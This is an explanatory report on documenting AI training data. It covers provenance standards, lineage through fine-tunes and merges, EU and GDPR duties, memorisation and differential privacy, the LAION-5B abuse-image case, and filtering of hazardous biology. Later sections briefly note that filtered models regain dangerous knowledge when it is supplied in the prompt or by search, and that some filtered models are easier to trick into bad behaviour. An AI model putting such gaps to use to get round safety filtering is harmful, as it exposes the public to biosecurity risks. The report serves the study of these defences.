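A Croissant extension by Jain and colleagues has fields for personal and sensitive information, data governance and sharing agreements. Croissant is less well suited to recording unlawful copies. It requires a licence for every dataset, but a crawl of a million sites has no single licence, and the correct licence for a textbook doesn't show that the company's copy was pirated. None of Croissant's required or recommended fields covers hazard. A developer could link the data to an outside vocabulary of hazard grades, but this would help only if others used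 the same vocabulary.

Use of Croissant is spreading quickly. MLCommons counted 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata in February 2026, and the Open Data Institute reports over 800,000 on the hosting platform Hugging Face alone. These totals don't show how many datasets have a useful history, because a platform can generate the basic description from an existing data card. In 2026, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began requiring researchers who submit a dataset to also describe its limitations, likely biases and intended uses in the Croissant file (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*). A program checks that the file is complete and correctly formatted, but this doesn't establish that it is accurate.

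### Bills of materials

Software companies use a bill of materials, a list of every component in a product, to find which products contain a faulty part. The same idea works for AI if the list includes datasets and models, and two open standards now cover both.

SPDX is an older licensing standard, and Croissant recommends its list of standard licences. Version 3.0.1 of the specification (SPDX, 2024) covers AI models and datasets, along with their provenance, integrity and licences. Its *Dataset* profile requires each dataset to have both a declared licence, which the supplier states, and a concluded licence, which the record's author believes applies after looking into it. Recording both is a sensible response to the errors that the Data Provenance Initiative found, because a reviewer can see where the two differ and ask why.

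The SPDX field *useSensitivePersonalInformation* records whether a model used sensitive personal information, such as biometric data or addresses, in training or could use it in operation. SPDX has a matching field for datasets. A hospital that sees a "yes" knows to ask more questions, but the field doesn't show whose data they are, how many people they concern or on what legal basis the developer holds them. The developer would have to put those facts elsewhere in the record.

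CycloneDX began in 2017 in OWASP, a community of software security specialists, and became an international standard in December 2025, according to Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424*. Its most useful feature for derived models is a "pedigree" section that lists a component's ancestors. In an example from CycloneDX, a text-to-speech model's entry lists the earlier model it was derived from, with that model's version number and links to its model card and to a record of how its developer made it. The standard also covers claims, attestations and supporting evidence, so our company could attach an auditor's statement to its claim that it removed the virology papers, and keep the papers' titles out of the file.

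Neither SPDX nor CycloneDX has become the dominant standard. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), which describes how the AI part of SPDX was developed, presents that part as one credible option and CycloneDX as another. For our company, the choice of format matters less than keeping the dataset's identifiers and hashes the same in all its documents. The company could reasonably use Croissant for each dataset, a bill of materials for the finished model, and prose to explain its reasons.

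### A base model, a fine-tune and a merge

The record becomes more fragile once other people build on the model. Suppose the company releases its model with open weights. The model has 8 billion weights and was trained on 12 trillion tokens. A university laboratory fine-tunes it on 600 million tokens of virology data, which the laboratory holds under an agreement that allows only non-commercial research by approved people. The laboratory then publishes the fine-tuned model. A hobbyist merges the laboratory's model with another fine-tune of the same base, one that is good at programming, by averaging their weights.

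| Model | What its card must include | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Exact version and a hash of the weights; summary of the data; removal of the virology papers, with a note that this applies only to this version | The laboratory can't tell what the base model lacks, or whether its own data will put that back |
| Laboratory's fine-tune | Base version; name, terms and token count of the virology dataset; a warning that the base model's filtering no longer describes this model; new safety tests | Users assume that the model has seen no dangerous virology, and the dataset's owner can't see where the data went |
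| Hobbyist's merge | Both parent models with versions and hashes; merging method and proportions; the virology data and its terms; the history of the programming model; new safety tests | Nobody can find this model if the virology dataset has to be withdrawn or proves more dangerous than expected |

The training history is easiest to lose at the merge, because merging uses no data. The hobbyist runs a short program on two files of weights and may never have heard of the virology dataset. If the laboratory left the dataset out of its card, the hobbyist has no record of it to pass on.

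Copying a card can do more damage than leaving it out. If the hobbyist copies the company's card, readers will see the statement that the developer removed dangerous virology before pretraining, which is accurate for the base model but badly misleading for the merged one. Chae and colleagues address this problem in a proposed template for open-weight models. The developer of a derived model may refer to the base model's card but not copy it word for word, must extend the list of ancestors, and must repeat the safety tests after any significant modification. The template is only a proposal, though, and hobbyists have little reason to do this work. A platform could help by filling in the list of ancestors automatically when someone uploads a derived model, as Chae and colleagues suggest for future work.

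A derived model's record also needs to include the terms of use of its sources. Chae and colleagues note that DeepSeek's distilled models come under both the permissive MIT licence and the licences of their base models. Even a permissive licence for the weights doesn't settle the rights of people who own the training data. It is a hard legal question whether the laboratory's non-commercial condition binds someone who uses the merged model, and that person can't ask it without knowing that the condition exists.

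### Models trained on another model's output

A developer can also pass on what a model has learned without copying any weights. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the answers or probabilities that a "teacher" model produces. A teacher can also write synthetic training examples, or score the student's answers so that the student learns which kinds to prefer. Chae and colleagues examined the cards of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face and found that developers rarely disclose these influences in a standard way. They call this a "hidden heritage problem", because users can't tell whether a model's behavior, such as what it refuses to answer, came from its own developer or from another model.

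The template has fields for the teacher model's name and provider, what the developer used it for, which abilities or safety behaviour it influenced, and what proportion of the training data it produced. It separates models that supplied training signals from those that only graded the finished model, because grading doesn't affect the weights. Another field records whether the developer filtered the synthetic data.

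That last question is important for hazardous data. Our company might remove every virology paper from its crawl and then buy a million science questions written by a model that had read those papers. The same facts could return in new words, which neither a list of blocked sources nor a set of hashes would catch. The company would also need to run a content filter on the synthetic data and record that it did.

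If the teacher is a closed model, the record can usually give only its name. Sometimes even the name is unknown, because web pages now contain a great deal of text that models wrote, mostly without labels. The European Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that public synthetic data "may be indistinguishable from other publicly accessible data". An accurate record will therefore have some entries marked "unknown", and a reviewer should probably be more suspicious of the record for a large web crawl if it has none.

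### When a modifier takes on the provider's duties

The EU's AI Act may leave these gaps open for smaller modifications. It can treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one, but the European Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025 limit this to changes that make a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

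The laboratory is nowhere near that. For many large language models, the guidelines estimate training compute as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The base model took about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²), or 5.8 × 10²³ operations, and a third of that is 1.9 × 10²³. The laboratory used about 2.9 × 10¹⁹. Since P is the same for both, the test comes down to the number of tokens, and the laboratory would have needed more than 4 trillion of them. It used 600 million.

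A modifier who doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it does not. The laboratory would fall far below both thresholds.

It is harder to tell whether someone who merges models is a provider. Averaging two sets of weights takes almost no computing power, which suggests that the hobbyist isn't one. But to determine whether a model poses systemic risk, the guidelines add up the compute that went into all the merged weights. They don't explain how that rule fits with the one-third test. For distillation, the systemic-risk calculation leaves out the compute used to train the teacher but includes the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't public, even for examples the developer threw away.

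Compute is a reasonable proxy for how much new data a modifier used, which is one reason the Commission chose it, but it is a poor measure of danger because a small, well-chosen dataset can restore knowledge that the original developer removed. The word "indicative" leaves some room to argue that the laboratory's fine-tune counts as a significant change anyway. The European Commission's *General FAQ* weakens that argument, since it says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and identifies those circumstances with the one-third threshold. Neither text is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

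The outcome depends on who does the fine-tuning. If the company had fine-tuned its own model on the same virology data, the Commission would have treated the result as the same model, and the company would have had to update its public summary. Because an independent laboratory did it, the Act's rules for general-purpose models probably require no new document from anyone. Even a modifier who crosses the threshold has to describe only the modification, so someone who wants the full history must collect a separate document for each ancestor model, and those documents may not exist.

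## Documenting personal data and illegal material

Most people whose posts are in the company's crawl will never see the provenance record, and at best will see the model card. To be useful to them and to a regulator, the card should state whose data the company used, what kind of data it was, and the legal basis for using it. It should also state how the company removed personal details, how often that failed, whether the model can repeat its training data, and any formal privacy guarantee.

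### Whose data, on what basis, and what was left in

A model card that lists "web pages, including health forums" describes the source of the data but not the people in it. The company could instead state that the data include posts in which adults describe their own illnesses and those of relatives, often with a username, a town and a list of medicines. The relatives are easy to overlook because they never joined the forum. A patient who reads this description can tell that it may concern her, without the company identifying anyone.

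The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. Developers who train on web pages usually rely on "legitimate interests". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities that enforce the regulation, describes the test for this basis in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The company must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest. It must need the data for that purpose and have no less intrusive way to achieve it. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest. A sentence or two on each point in the model card would give a patient more to dispute than the bare words "legitimate interests". The card should also explain how she can exercise her right to object.

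Using health data is harder to justify because they belong to the GDPR's "special categories", for which a company also needs a specific exception, such as explicit consent or the person having plainly made the data public. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026), the DPC reports that several companies had planned to train on private messages reached through users' AI agents, but gave up the plan after the DPC told them it would break the GDPR. The DPC also warned them not to train on special category data unless they comply fully with the regulation. Our company's forum posts were public, but its card still has to name the exception it relies on.

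Model cards are vaguest about the removal of personal data. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes "advanced data filtering processes to reduce personal information from training data" but gives no amounts or error rates. These are not difficult to measure. Suppose our company takes 500 of the forum's 36,500 pages, marks every name by hand and finds 1,200. Its tool removed 1,140 of them, or 95%. At that rate, about 4,400 names remain in the full set. The tool also deleted 90 words that were not patients' names, including the "Crohn" in Crohn's disease, which makes the data worse for medical questions. The card should give both error rates, the sample size and the kinds of name the tool missed most often. It should also state that the rates cover only names, since a patient may be recognisable without one.

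Names that screening misses matter even if there are few of them. *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* shows that a model may memorise the sensitive text that gets through, and that an attacker can exploit this just by querying the model.

### Whether the model can repeat its training data

The usual test for memorisation gives a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checks whether it produces the rest. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) used this test in *VaultGemma*, a report on a Google model. They sampled about a million passages, gave the model 50 tokens of each and compared its next 50 with the original. They counted a perfect match as exact memorisation and a match with up to 10% of edits as approximate memorisation.

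A model card needs to report both exact and approximate memorisation rates, because a patient's story with two words changed is still about her. In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google found roughly 24 times as much approximate as exact memorisation on average, so a card with only the exact rate would omit most of the memorisation. Google saw no personal information in the outputs it classed as memorised, and concluded only that the rate of personal information was below its detection thresholds.

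An average over all the training data can hide a bad result for one source. Our company should run the test on the forum pages separately and pay particular attention to posts that other sites copied, because memorisation is more likely there. It should also publish the number of passages and the type of prompt. Other attacks, including tests of whether a given text was in the training data, may succeed even if this one fails.

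### Differential privacy and epsilon

Tests can only show what particular attacks achieved, whereas differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on what any attack could achieve. The idea is easiest to understand through the example of a survey.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people in a town have a stigmatised illness. Each person secretly flips a coin. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who is ill answers "yes" 75% of the time, and someone who is healthy does so 25% of the time. A "yes" is therefore three times as likely from an ill person, which is some evidence of illness but far from proof. The researcher can still estimate how many people are ill. If 30% of the town answers "yes", about 10% is ill, because 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.30.

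Epsilon (ε) is the natural logarithm of that ratio. Here it is ln 3, or about 1.1. A smaller epsilon means the answer reveals less about any one person.

For a model, the comparison is between training with and without one record. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record, M the training procedure and S any set of models that it might produce. Training is differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

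Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The delta (δ) is a small allowance for outcomes in which the ratio exceeds the limit. If we ignore δ, the table shows how far a finished model could raise an attacker's suspicion that a particular record was in the training data.

| ε | Largest ratio (e^ε) | Suspicion of 50% rises to at most | Suspicion of 1% rises to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
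| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |

"Trained with differential privacy" means almost nothing unless the model card also gives the value of epsilon. At an epsilon of 8, the formal guarantee still allows an attacker to be nearly certain whether a particular record was in the training data, although real attacks may be much less accurate than this limit.

### What VaultGemma's epsilon promises

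VaultGemma is an open-weight language model with 1 billion parameters that Google pretrained entirely with differential privacy. At each step, the training algorithm caps any one example's influence on the weights and then adds random noise. Sinha and colleagues state an epsilon of at most 2.0 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

The guarantee protects a sequence, which is a fixed-length stretch of text, rather than a person. Google packed its documents into these sequences, so a long document may span several. Google could also draw the same document up to seven times, and repeated sequences count separately. Under the standard rule for groups of records, seven identical sequences have a combined epsilon of up to 14. The permitted ratio is then about 1.2 million, which is hardly a limit. The guarantee is similarly weak for a patient who wrote 200 posts over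 five years.

The guarantee also does not prevent the model from learning anything that many sequences have in common. If a politician's illness appears in thousands of news stories, the model may well repeat it. Epsilon does not show whether Google collected the text lawfully, and the guarantee does not cover data that someone else adds by fine-tuning the model later.

Within these limits, differential privacy works well. Sinha and colleagues detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, which was trained with it, but detected some in every Gemma model trained without it. However, VaultGemma scored only 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, against 40% for a Gemma 3 model of the same size, and overall it performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) identifies one reason why this loss of ability may be larger than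 necessary: differential privacy protects every sentence equally, although only a small part of an email, say, is confidential.

Many developers will prefer to apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning, because this takes less compute. Sinha and colleagues warn that this can create a false sense of security, because the model may already have memorised personal details in pretraining. A card that claims differential privacy should therefore give epsilon, delta, the unit of protection and the training stages covered.

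### Whether the model itself contains personal data

European regulators also ask whether a model's weights contain personal data, because this determines whether the GDPR applies to the finished model. If they do, anyone who runs the model may be processing the data of people in the training set, but running an anonymous model may fall outside the regulation.

In September 2024 the Irish authority asked the EDPB whether models trained on personal data are anonymous. The board answered in December that they are not always anonymous, so authorities have to judge each one. Some clearly are not, such as a model fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it. Others count as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident.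 Both conditions must hold for every person in the training data, taking account of all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. The test will be harder to meet for an open-weight model than for one that only a company's own employees can access.

In a footnote to the VaultGemma report, Google says it does not mean to imply that a model "contains" its training data in the sense of holding a copy, but accepts that a model can sometimes generate such data. The EDPB agrees that weights are not ordinary records, but considers that personal information may remain "absorbed" in them. The two descriptions of the technology are similar, and legally the word "contains" matters less than whether someone can extract the data.

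Reporting an epsilon would help a developer make its case, since the EDPB mentions differential privacy as an example of an effective technique. It would not settle the matter, because a guarantee like VaultGemma's applies to a sequence rather than to any person, as the EDPB's test does. The EDPB also treats successful tests as evidence of resistance only to the attacks that the developer tried.

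Authorities should ideally find the following in a developer's files:

- the data protection impact assessment (an analysis of the risks to people, made before the processing starts), or the reasons for not making one
- the advice of the company's data protection officer
- the measures taken to make identification less likely, for each source of training data, with web addresses and the threats considered
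- the measures taken at later stages of the model's life
- evidence of resistance to attack, including who tested the model, when, how and with what results
- the documents given to companies that deploy the model and to the people whose data it used, including the remaining risks

A model card belongs under the last item, and a good provenance record would supply much of the third. If an authority can't confirm from the files that the model is anonymous, it may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. Claiming anonymity on a card without evidence is therefore risky.

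Developers still have a reason to claim that a model is anonymous. If a company trained unlawfully on personal data but the resulting model is truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the earlier breach should not affect the model's later use. If personal data remain in the model, a hospital must make an appropriate check that the developer did not break the law before adopting it. The check should cover the source of the data and any finding against the developer by a court or regulator. A model card that describes the data only as "diverse" gives the hospital too little information for this check.

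### The faults the Irish regulator found

The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) draws on the Commission's supervision of AI products between 2021 and 2025. The Commission reports that it dealt with companies on about 180 products and assessed thousands of pages of risk assessments and other documents. Most of these cases ended with recommendations.

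The most common problem was transparency, which came up in 72% of the supervisors' decisions, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*. The DPC objected to notices that were hard to find, not addressed to users, or placed behind features people don't use. Some companies held back information for reasons they thought legitimate, for instance because criminals might evade a fraud detector if they knew how it worked. The figure covers companies that discussed their products with the regulator, so it may not be typical of the industry.

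The DPC told companies that "no amount of post-processing transparency" replaces the duty to inform people before the processing begins. A developer publishes a model card when it releases a model, months after training on the data, so even a thorough card can't serve as that notice.

The timing of impact assessments also matters. *The Data Protection Impact Assessment takes centre stage* (Morgan, Kowalski and Burke, 2024) describes an inquiry the DPC opened in September 2024 into whether Google had met any duty to make an assessment before it began using personal data to develop its PaLM 2 model. Dated entries in a provenance record would help a developer answer such a question.

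A card should also avoid presenting talks with a regulator as approval. The DPC required Meta and LinkedIn to improve their transparency and protect under-18s when training on users' data, but McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* notes that the DPC had not approved either company's processing or found it compliant.

### Health models in the United States

American health regulators were more prescriptive. Their HTI-1 rule, which the Department of Health and Human Services finalized at the end of 2023, required makers of certified health-record software to show users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied. A hospital could see what the tool was for, which patients the training data included or left out, how well they represented different groups, and how the tool performed in outside tests. The list focused mainly on whether a tool would work fairly on the hospital's own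 patients, and much less on the privacy of the patients in the training data.

In December 2025 the department proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would drop these "model card" requirements as part of a wider cut in regulation. The requirements stay in force unless a final rule removes them. If one does, hospitals that want the same information would have to require it in their purchase contracts.

### The LAION-5B case

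A developer can document illegal images in a dataset only if it knows they are there. LAION-5B's makers published a great deal about the dataset but still missed illegal images in it.

LAION, a German non-profit, released the dataset in 2022 for training image generators. It contained about 5.85 billion entries, each with a caption and other details. Gizmodo explained that the dataset was a list of links and held no images. Developers used the links to download the pictures from the original websites.

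By the standards of the field, LAION documented the dataset well. Its paper included a datasheet of the kind Gebru and colleagues had proposed. An automatic classifier scored how likely each image was to be unsafe, and LAION warned users that the collection was uncurated and could lead to disturbing material. But a developer could not have learned from any of this that some of the links led to known images of child sexual abuse.

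Fortune (2023) reports that the discovery began in September 2023, when another researcher alerted David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, to suspicious keywords in the image descriptions of a public dataset. Thiel could not lawfully hold the images, so he used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that compares pictures with the fingerprints of known abuse images. Unlike a SHA-256 hash, a PhotoDNA fingerprint changes little if someone resizes the picture, so it can match altered copies.

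Thiel published the results in December in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023). The study found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), of which outside experts confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection provided the outside check, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). The true number was probably higher, because PhotoDNA recognises only images that someone has already reported, and many of the links no longer worked by the time Thiel tested them.

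Ordinary spot checks would almost certainly have missed the suspected images. They made up about one entry in 1.8 million, so a reviewer who opened 10,000 entries at random would have had roughly one chance in 180 of seeing one. An outside check with the right tool found the problem, which the documentation had not revealed. That check was possible because anyone could read LAION's captions and follow its links. Thiel scanned no other dataset, and outsiders could not have scanned a private one in the same way.

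Our company should describe its check in enough detail for someone to repeat it. The model card should state which organisations' fingerprint lists the company used and on what date, what share of the images it scanned, how many matched, and to whom it reported them. The date matters because the lists grow, so an image that passed in March may match in June. OpenAI's GPT-5 card mentions "safety classifiers" that help to keep out sexual content involving minors, but gives none of these details.

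LAION took down LAION-5B and an older dataset, LAION-400M, as the findings came out. In August 2024 it reissued LAION-5B as Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection groups and the Stanford researchers. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* (2024) put the word "cleaned" in quotation marks when reporting the return. Some caution is reasonable, because the clean-up could catch only what was on those lists. LAION also could not change the copies that developers had already made. A developer who downloaded the images in 2022 may still hold some that are no longer online, and would need its own hashes and download dates to find them.

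The models were harder to deal with than the list. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* names Stable Diffusion among the models trained on the dataset, and Hendrix (2023) identifies version 1.5. It is uncertain how much the illegal images changed what the model can produce. Researchers had previously thought that such tools made abusive images by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from harmless photographs of children (Fortune, 2023). A model can still do that after a developer has deleted every known abuse image, so a model card should not present the deletion as proof that the model is safe. Thiel thought the illegal images probably had some further influence, and recommended that people stop distributing models that were based on version 1.5 and lacked safeguards.

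Version 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face until the end of August 2024, eight months after the report. The company Runway then removed it and described the removal as the planned retirement of an old research model. By then people had downloaded it many times and built many other models from it, and copies of the original still circulate.

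## Documenting hazardous material that was filtered out

A developer can search its data for child abuse images by comparing the data with fingerprints of known images that other organisations have collected. No comparable list exists of texts that are too dangerous for a model to learn from, so each developer decides for itself what to remove. Our company removed several thousand virology papers before pretraining, and no law requires it to publish the criteria it used. A reviewer cannot check a bare claim to have filtered for safety, so the model card needs a filtering statement that sets out what the developer removed, how, how much and with what effect.

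### What a filtering statement needs

A useful statement covers six things:

- the hazard, and who defined it
- the method, and the threshold for removing a document
- error rates on a sample that people have labelled by hand
- the share of the data removed at each stage of training
- test results with and without the filter
- what the developer left in

"Dangerous virology" could mean any paper on Ebola, or only papers with laboratory methods for making a virus spread more easily. A filter using the broad definition would remove much of what a doctor might ask the model about. Whether a text is harmful also depends on its context, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, so two careful people can disagree about the same paper. A reader should at least know whether virologists or the company's engineers wrote the definition.

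Many filters score each document and remove those above a threshold that the developer chooses. A lower threshold removes more dangerous documents but also more harmless ones. Readers therefore learn little from "We used a classifier" unless the developer also reports the threshold, or at least the resulting error rates.

To measure those rates, people have to read a sample of the papers. Suppose a term search finds 90,000 virology papers in our company's data, and the company's classifier removes 6,200 of them. Two virologists read a random 2,000 of the 90,000 without seeing the classifier's scores, and judge 120 to be hazardous. The classifier had removed 108 of those (90%) and missed 12. It had also removed 30 of the 1,880 harmless papers (1.6%). At the same rates, about 540 hazardous papers from the full 90,000 are still in the training data, and about 1,350 harmless ones were removed.

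The card should give the 540 as well as the 90%, because the percentage alone is too reassuring. It should also give the sample size, because with only 120 hazardous papers in the sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 17%. The estimate also leaves out any hazardous paper that the term search didn't find.

The share of data removed is a poor measure of how well a filter works. If a paper averages 10,000 tokens, the company's 6,200 papers come to 62 million tokens, or 0.0005% of the 12 trillion it trained on. Removing that little may still be effective, because a few papers may hold most of the dangerous detail, while a filter that removes a tenth of the data may simply be crude. The statement should give the amount removed in both documents and tokens, because a scientific paper is much longer than a typical web page, and should include a separate figure for fine-tuning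 data.

To measure the filter's effect, the developer has to train two models that differ only in the filtering and give both the same tests. Without the unfiltered model, nobody can tell whether a low score on dangerous biology is due to the filter, the model's small size or a shortage of science in the data. Training a second full-size model is expensive, so most developers would have to compare two smaller models and disclose that they did.

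The developer should also list known gaps in the filtering. A filter that works on English may miss the same facts in Russian. The developer may also have deliberately kept textbooks and vaccine research, and a reviewer can object to that choice only if the model card records it.

### What OpenAI published about gpt-oss

OpenAI released the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the removal of hazardous material in one sentence of its pretraining section. OpenAI filtered the data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing filters it had built for its earlier model GPT-4o. Those filters target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material.

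The sentence names the hazard and the origin of the filter, which is more than many cards offer. But OpenAI doesn't define "hazardous" or give a threshold, an error rate or the amount removed. It tested the finished larger model for dangerous biological capabilities, even after hostile fine-tuning, and weighed the results before release. Such tests can't show how much the filter contributed, because they measure the model as a whole.

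The card also leaves open how accurate the reused filter was on gpt-oss's training data. A filter's error rates depend on the text it is applied to, and OpenAI says it trained gpt-oss on text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. If GPT-4o's data had a different mix, the old error rates may not hold. OpenAI could have checked this by labelling a few thousand documents from the new data, and it may have done so without publishing the result.

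### What *Deep Ignorance* reported

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) gave a much fuller account. Researchers from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several language models from scratch, identical except for the filtering of their training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens were web text. The last 50 billion were for annealing, the stage in which a developer finishes pretraining on better and more specialised text, and included a great deal of science.

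The filter's first step flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. To build the list, the researchers had a language model pick out technical words from about 15,000 papers that experts had marked as related to biological threats, then dropped words that were too common in ordinary biology. In an optional second step, a small classifier trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents checked the flagged documents and cleared those it scored as harmless.

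The researchers' "strong filter" has no second step, so it removes everything that the term list flags. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 34.5 million of the 409,935,485 that EleutherAI reports in the project's model card, and 9.36% of the annealing documents, or about 8.3 million of 89 million. The researchers then trained the filtered models on some of the remaining text more than once, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

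The extra computing power needed for filtering was not much of an obstacle. The most demanding version, with the classifier at both stages, added 0.83% to the computing power used for training. The strong filter added less, because looking up words in a text takes little computation.

The researchers tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions written by experts. The questions cover knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself, so the score is a proxy for the dangerous knowledge. A model could score 46% on the original set by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. They also used a second format, called cloze, in which the model rates the likelihood of each of the four answers without seeing the others, and the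 most likely answer counts as its choice. Guessing would score 25% in either format.

| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed | Biology, cloze | Biology, multiple choice | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 36.34% | 42.97% | 56.05% |
| Term list only (the strong filter) | 8.42% | 9.36% | 24.44% | 35.37% | 55.53% |
| Term list in pretraining, term list and classifier in annealing | 8.42% | 4.96% | 26.77% | 33.99% | 57.88% |
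| Term list and classifier throughout, lenient threshold | 0.94% | 2.02% | 29.37% | 38.02% | 55.83% |

The strong filter reduced the model's score on the cloze questions to the level of guessing. Its average score on four common tests of general ability fell by about half a point. This is good evidence that filtering can remove a body of knowledge without badly damaging the model.

The multiple-choice result is less impressive, because the filtered model still scored ten points above chance. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn general tricks for such questions, and they may well be right. A filtering statement has to name the test, the format and the score expected from guessing. Readers given only the cloze score would conclude that the model knew nothing of the subject, when the multiple-choice score alone would lead them to think the filter had achieved less than half of its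 aim.

The bottom row shows why the threshold matters. It uses the same kind of classifier as the row above, but with a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.0105. At this more lenient threshold, the filter removed less than 1% of the pretraining documents, and the model kept more of the unwanted knowledge. The sentence "we removed hazardous biology with a term list and a classifier" could describe either model.

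The study probably overstates how well the filter works, because the researchers drew the filter's terms from the same collection of papers that the test's authors had used to write the questions. The filter might do worse on a danger that those papers don't cover. A developer can reduce this problem by having different experts write the test.

### What the strong filter got wrong

The term list caught 98% of the labelled documents it was meant to catch. But in a sample that included web pages as well as scientific papers, only 44% of the documents it flagged were on the target subject.

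The true figure for the training data is probably much worse, because about a third of the labelled sample was on target, compared with very little of the web. Suppose that 1% of the 410 million pretraining documents concerned the hazard. At a 98% catch rate, the filter would have found about 4 million of them. It removed 34.5 million documents, so almost nine in ten of those would have been harmless. O'Brien and colleagues accept that their filters are likely to have many false positives, and chose to remove too much rather than too little.

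They also printed random examples of what the filters removed, a practice worth copying. Even the version with the classifier removed an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament cut short by COVID-19, a news story on oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting software from being copied. Most of the removals from the question-and-answer site where the programmer posted were probably mistakes, while those from the scientific papers were mostly biomedical. The same filter can therefore be reasonable on one source and useless on another, and OpenAI took that risk when it reused GPT-4o's filters on a new dataset.

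Some filtering mistakes would matter to our company's users. For example, the filter deleted a summary of research on whether infections play a part in Crohn's disease. The four tests of general ability are mostly about other subjects, so losing such material would barely change the scores. A developer whose model will answer medical questions should test it on those separately, before and after filtering.

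Removing whole documents can discard harmless text along with the hazardous material. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents, and proposes filtering individual tokens instead. A filtering statement should therefore specify whether the developer removed documents, passages or individual tokens, since "1% removed" means something different in each case.

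The table compares what the two accounts tell a reader.

| Item | gpt-oss filtering passage | *Deep Ignorance* |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard and who defined it | Names weapons-related material, mainly biosecurity; no definition | Knowledge found in papers that experts had selected for a public benchmark |
| Method and threshold | Filters reused from GPT-4o; no threshold | At least two of 6,178 terms; classifier threshold of 0.0105 where used |
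| Error rates | None | Term list caught 98% of target documents; 44% of flagged documents were on target in the broader sample |
| Share removed | None | 8.42% in pretraining and 9.36% in annealing, for the strong filter |
| Results with and without the filter | None | Cloze score of 36.34% without and 24.44% with it |
| What was left in | None | No full account, but the researchers admit that they trained the classifier only on English |

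### What a filtered model can still do

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each question twice, with and without the abstract in the prompt. Without the abstract, the filtered models did little better than guessing. EleutherAI's blog post on the study, *Deep Ignorance*, explains that they came close to the unfiltered model when the abstract was included.

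Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from finding the same information online, which is a serious limit now that chatbots and agents routinely search the web. If the dangerous information is easy to find there, the filter may protect very little. A card that says material was removed should never imply that the model cannot help with it. The card should also state whether the developer tested the model with a search tool attached, because results with and without search can be very different.

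EleutherAI sees a possible benefit here for closed models. A company could leave dangerous biology out of the weights, keep it in a separate database, and connect that database only for users it trusts, such as a vaccine laboratory, so that only they get full answers. This doesn't work for open weights, because anyone who downloads the model can connect it to any database they like.

Filtering also works better on facts than on behaviour. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a technical answer requires facts found in only a small part of the data, while a model can be rude without any precise knowledge. Training on less material about a subject may also make it harder to teach the model when to refuse questions about it, according to work cited in *Shaping capabilities with token-level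 data filtering*. Our company's statement should be about virology knowledge and not imply that the model is better behaved in general.

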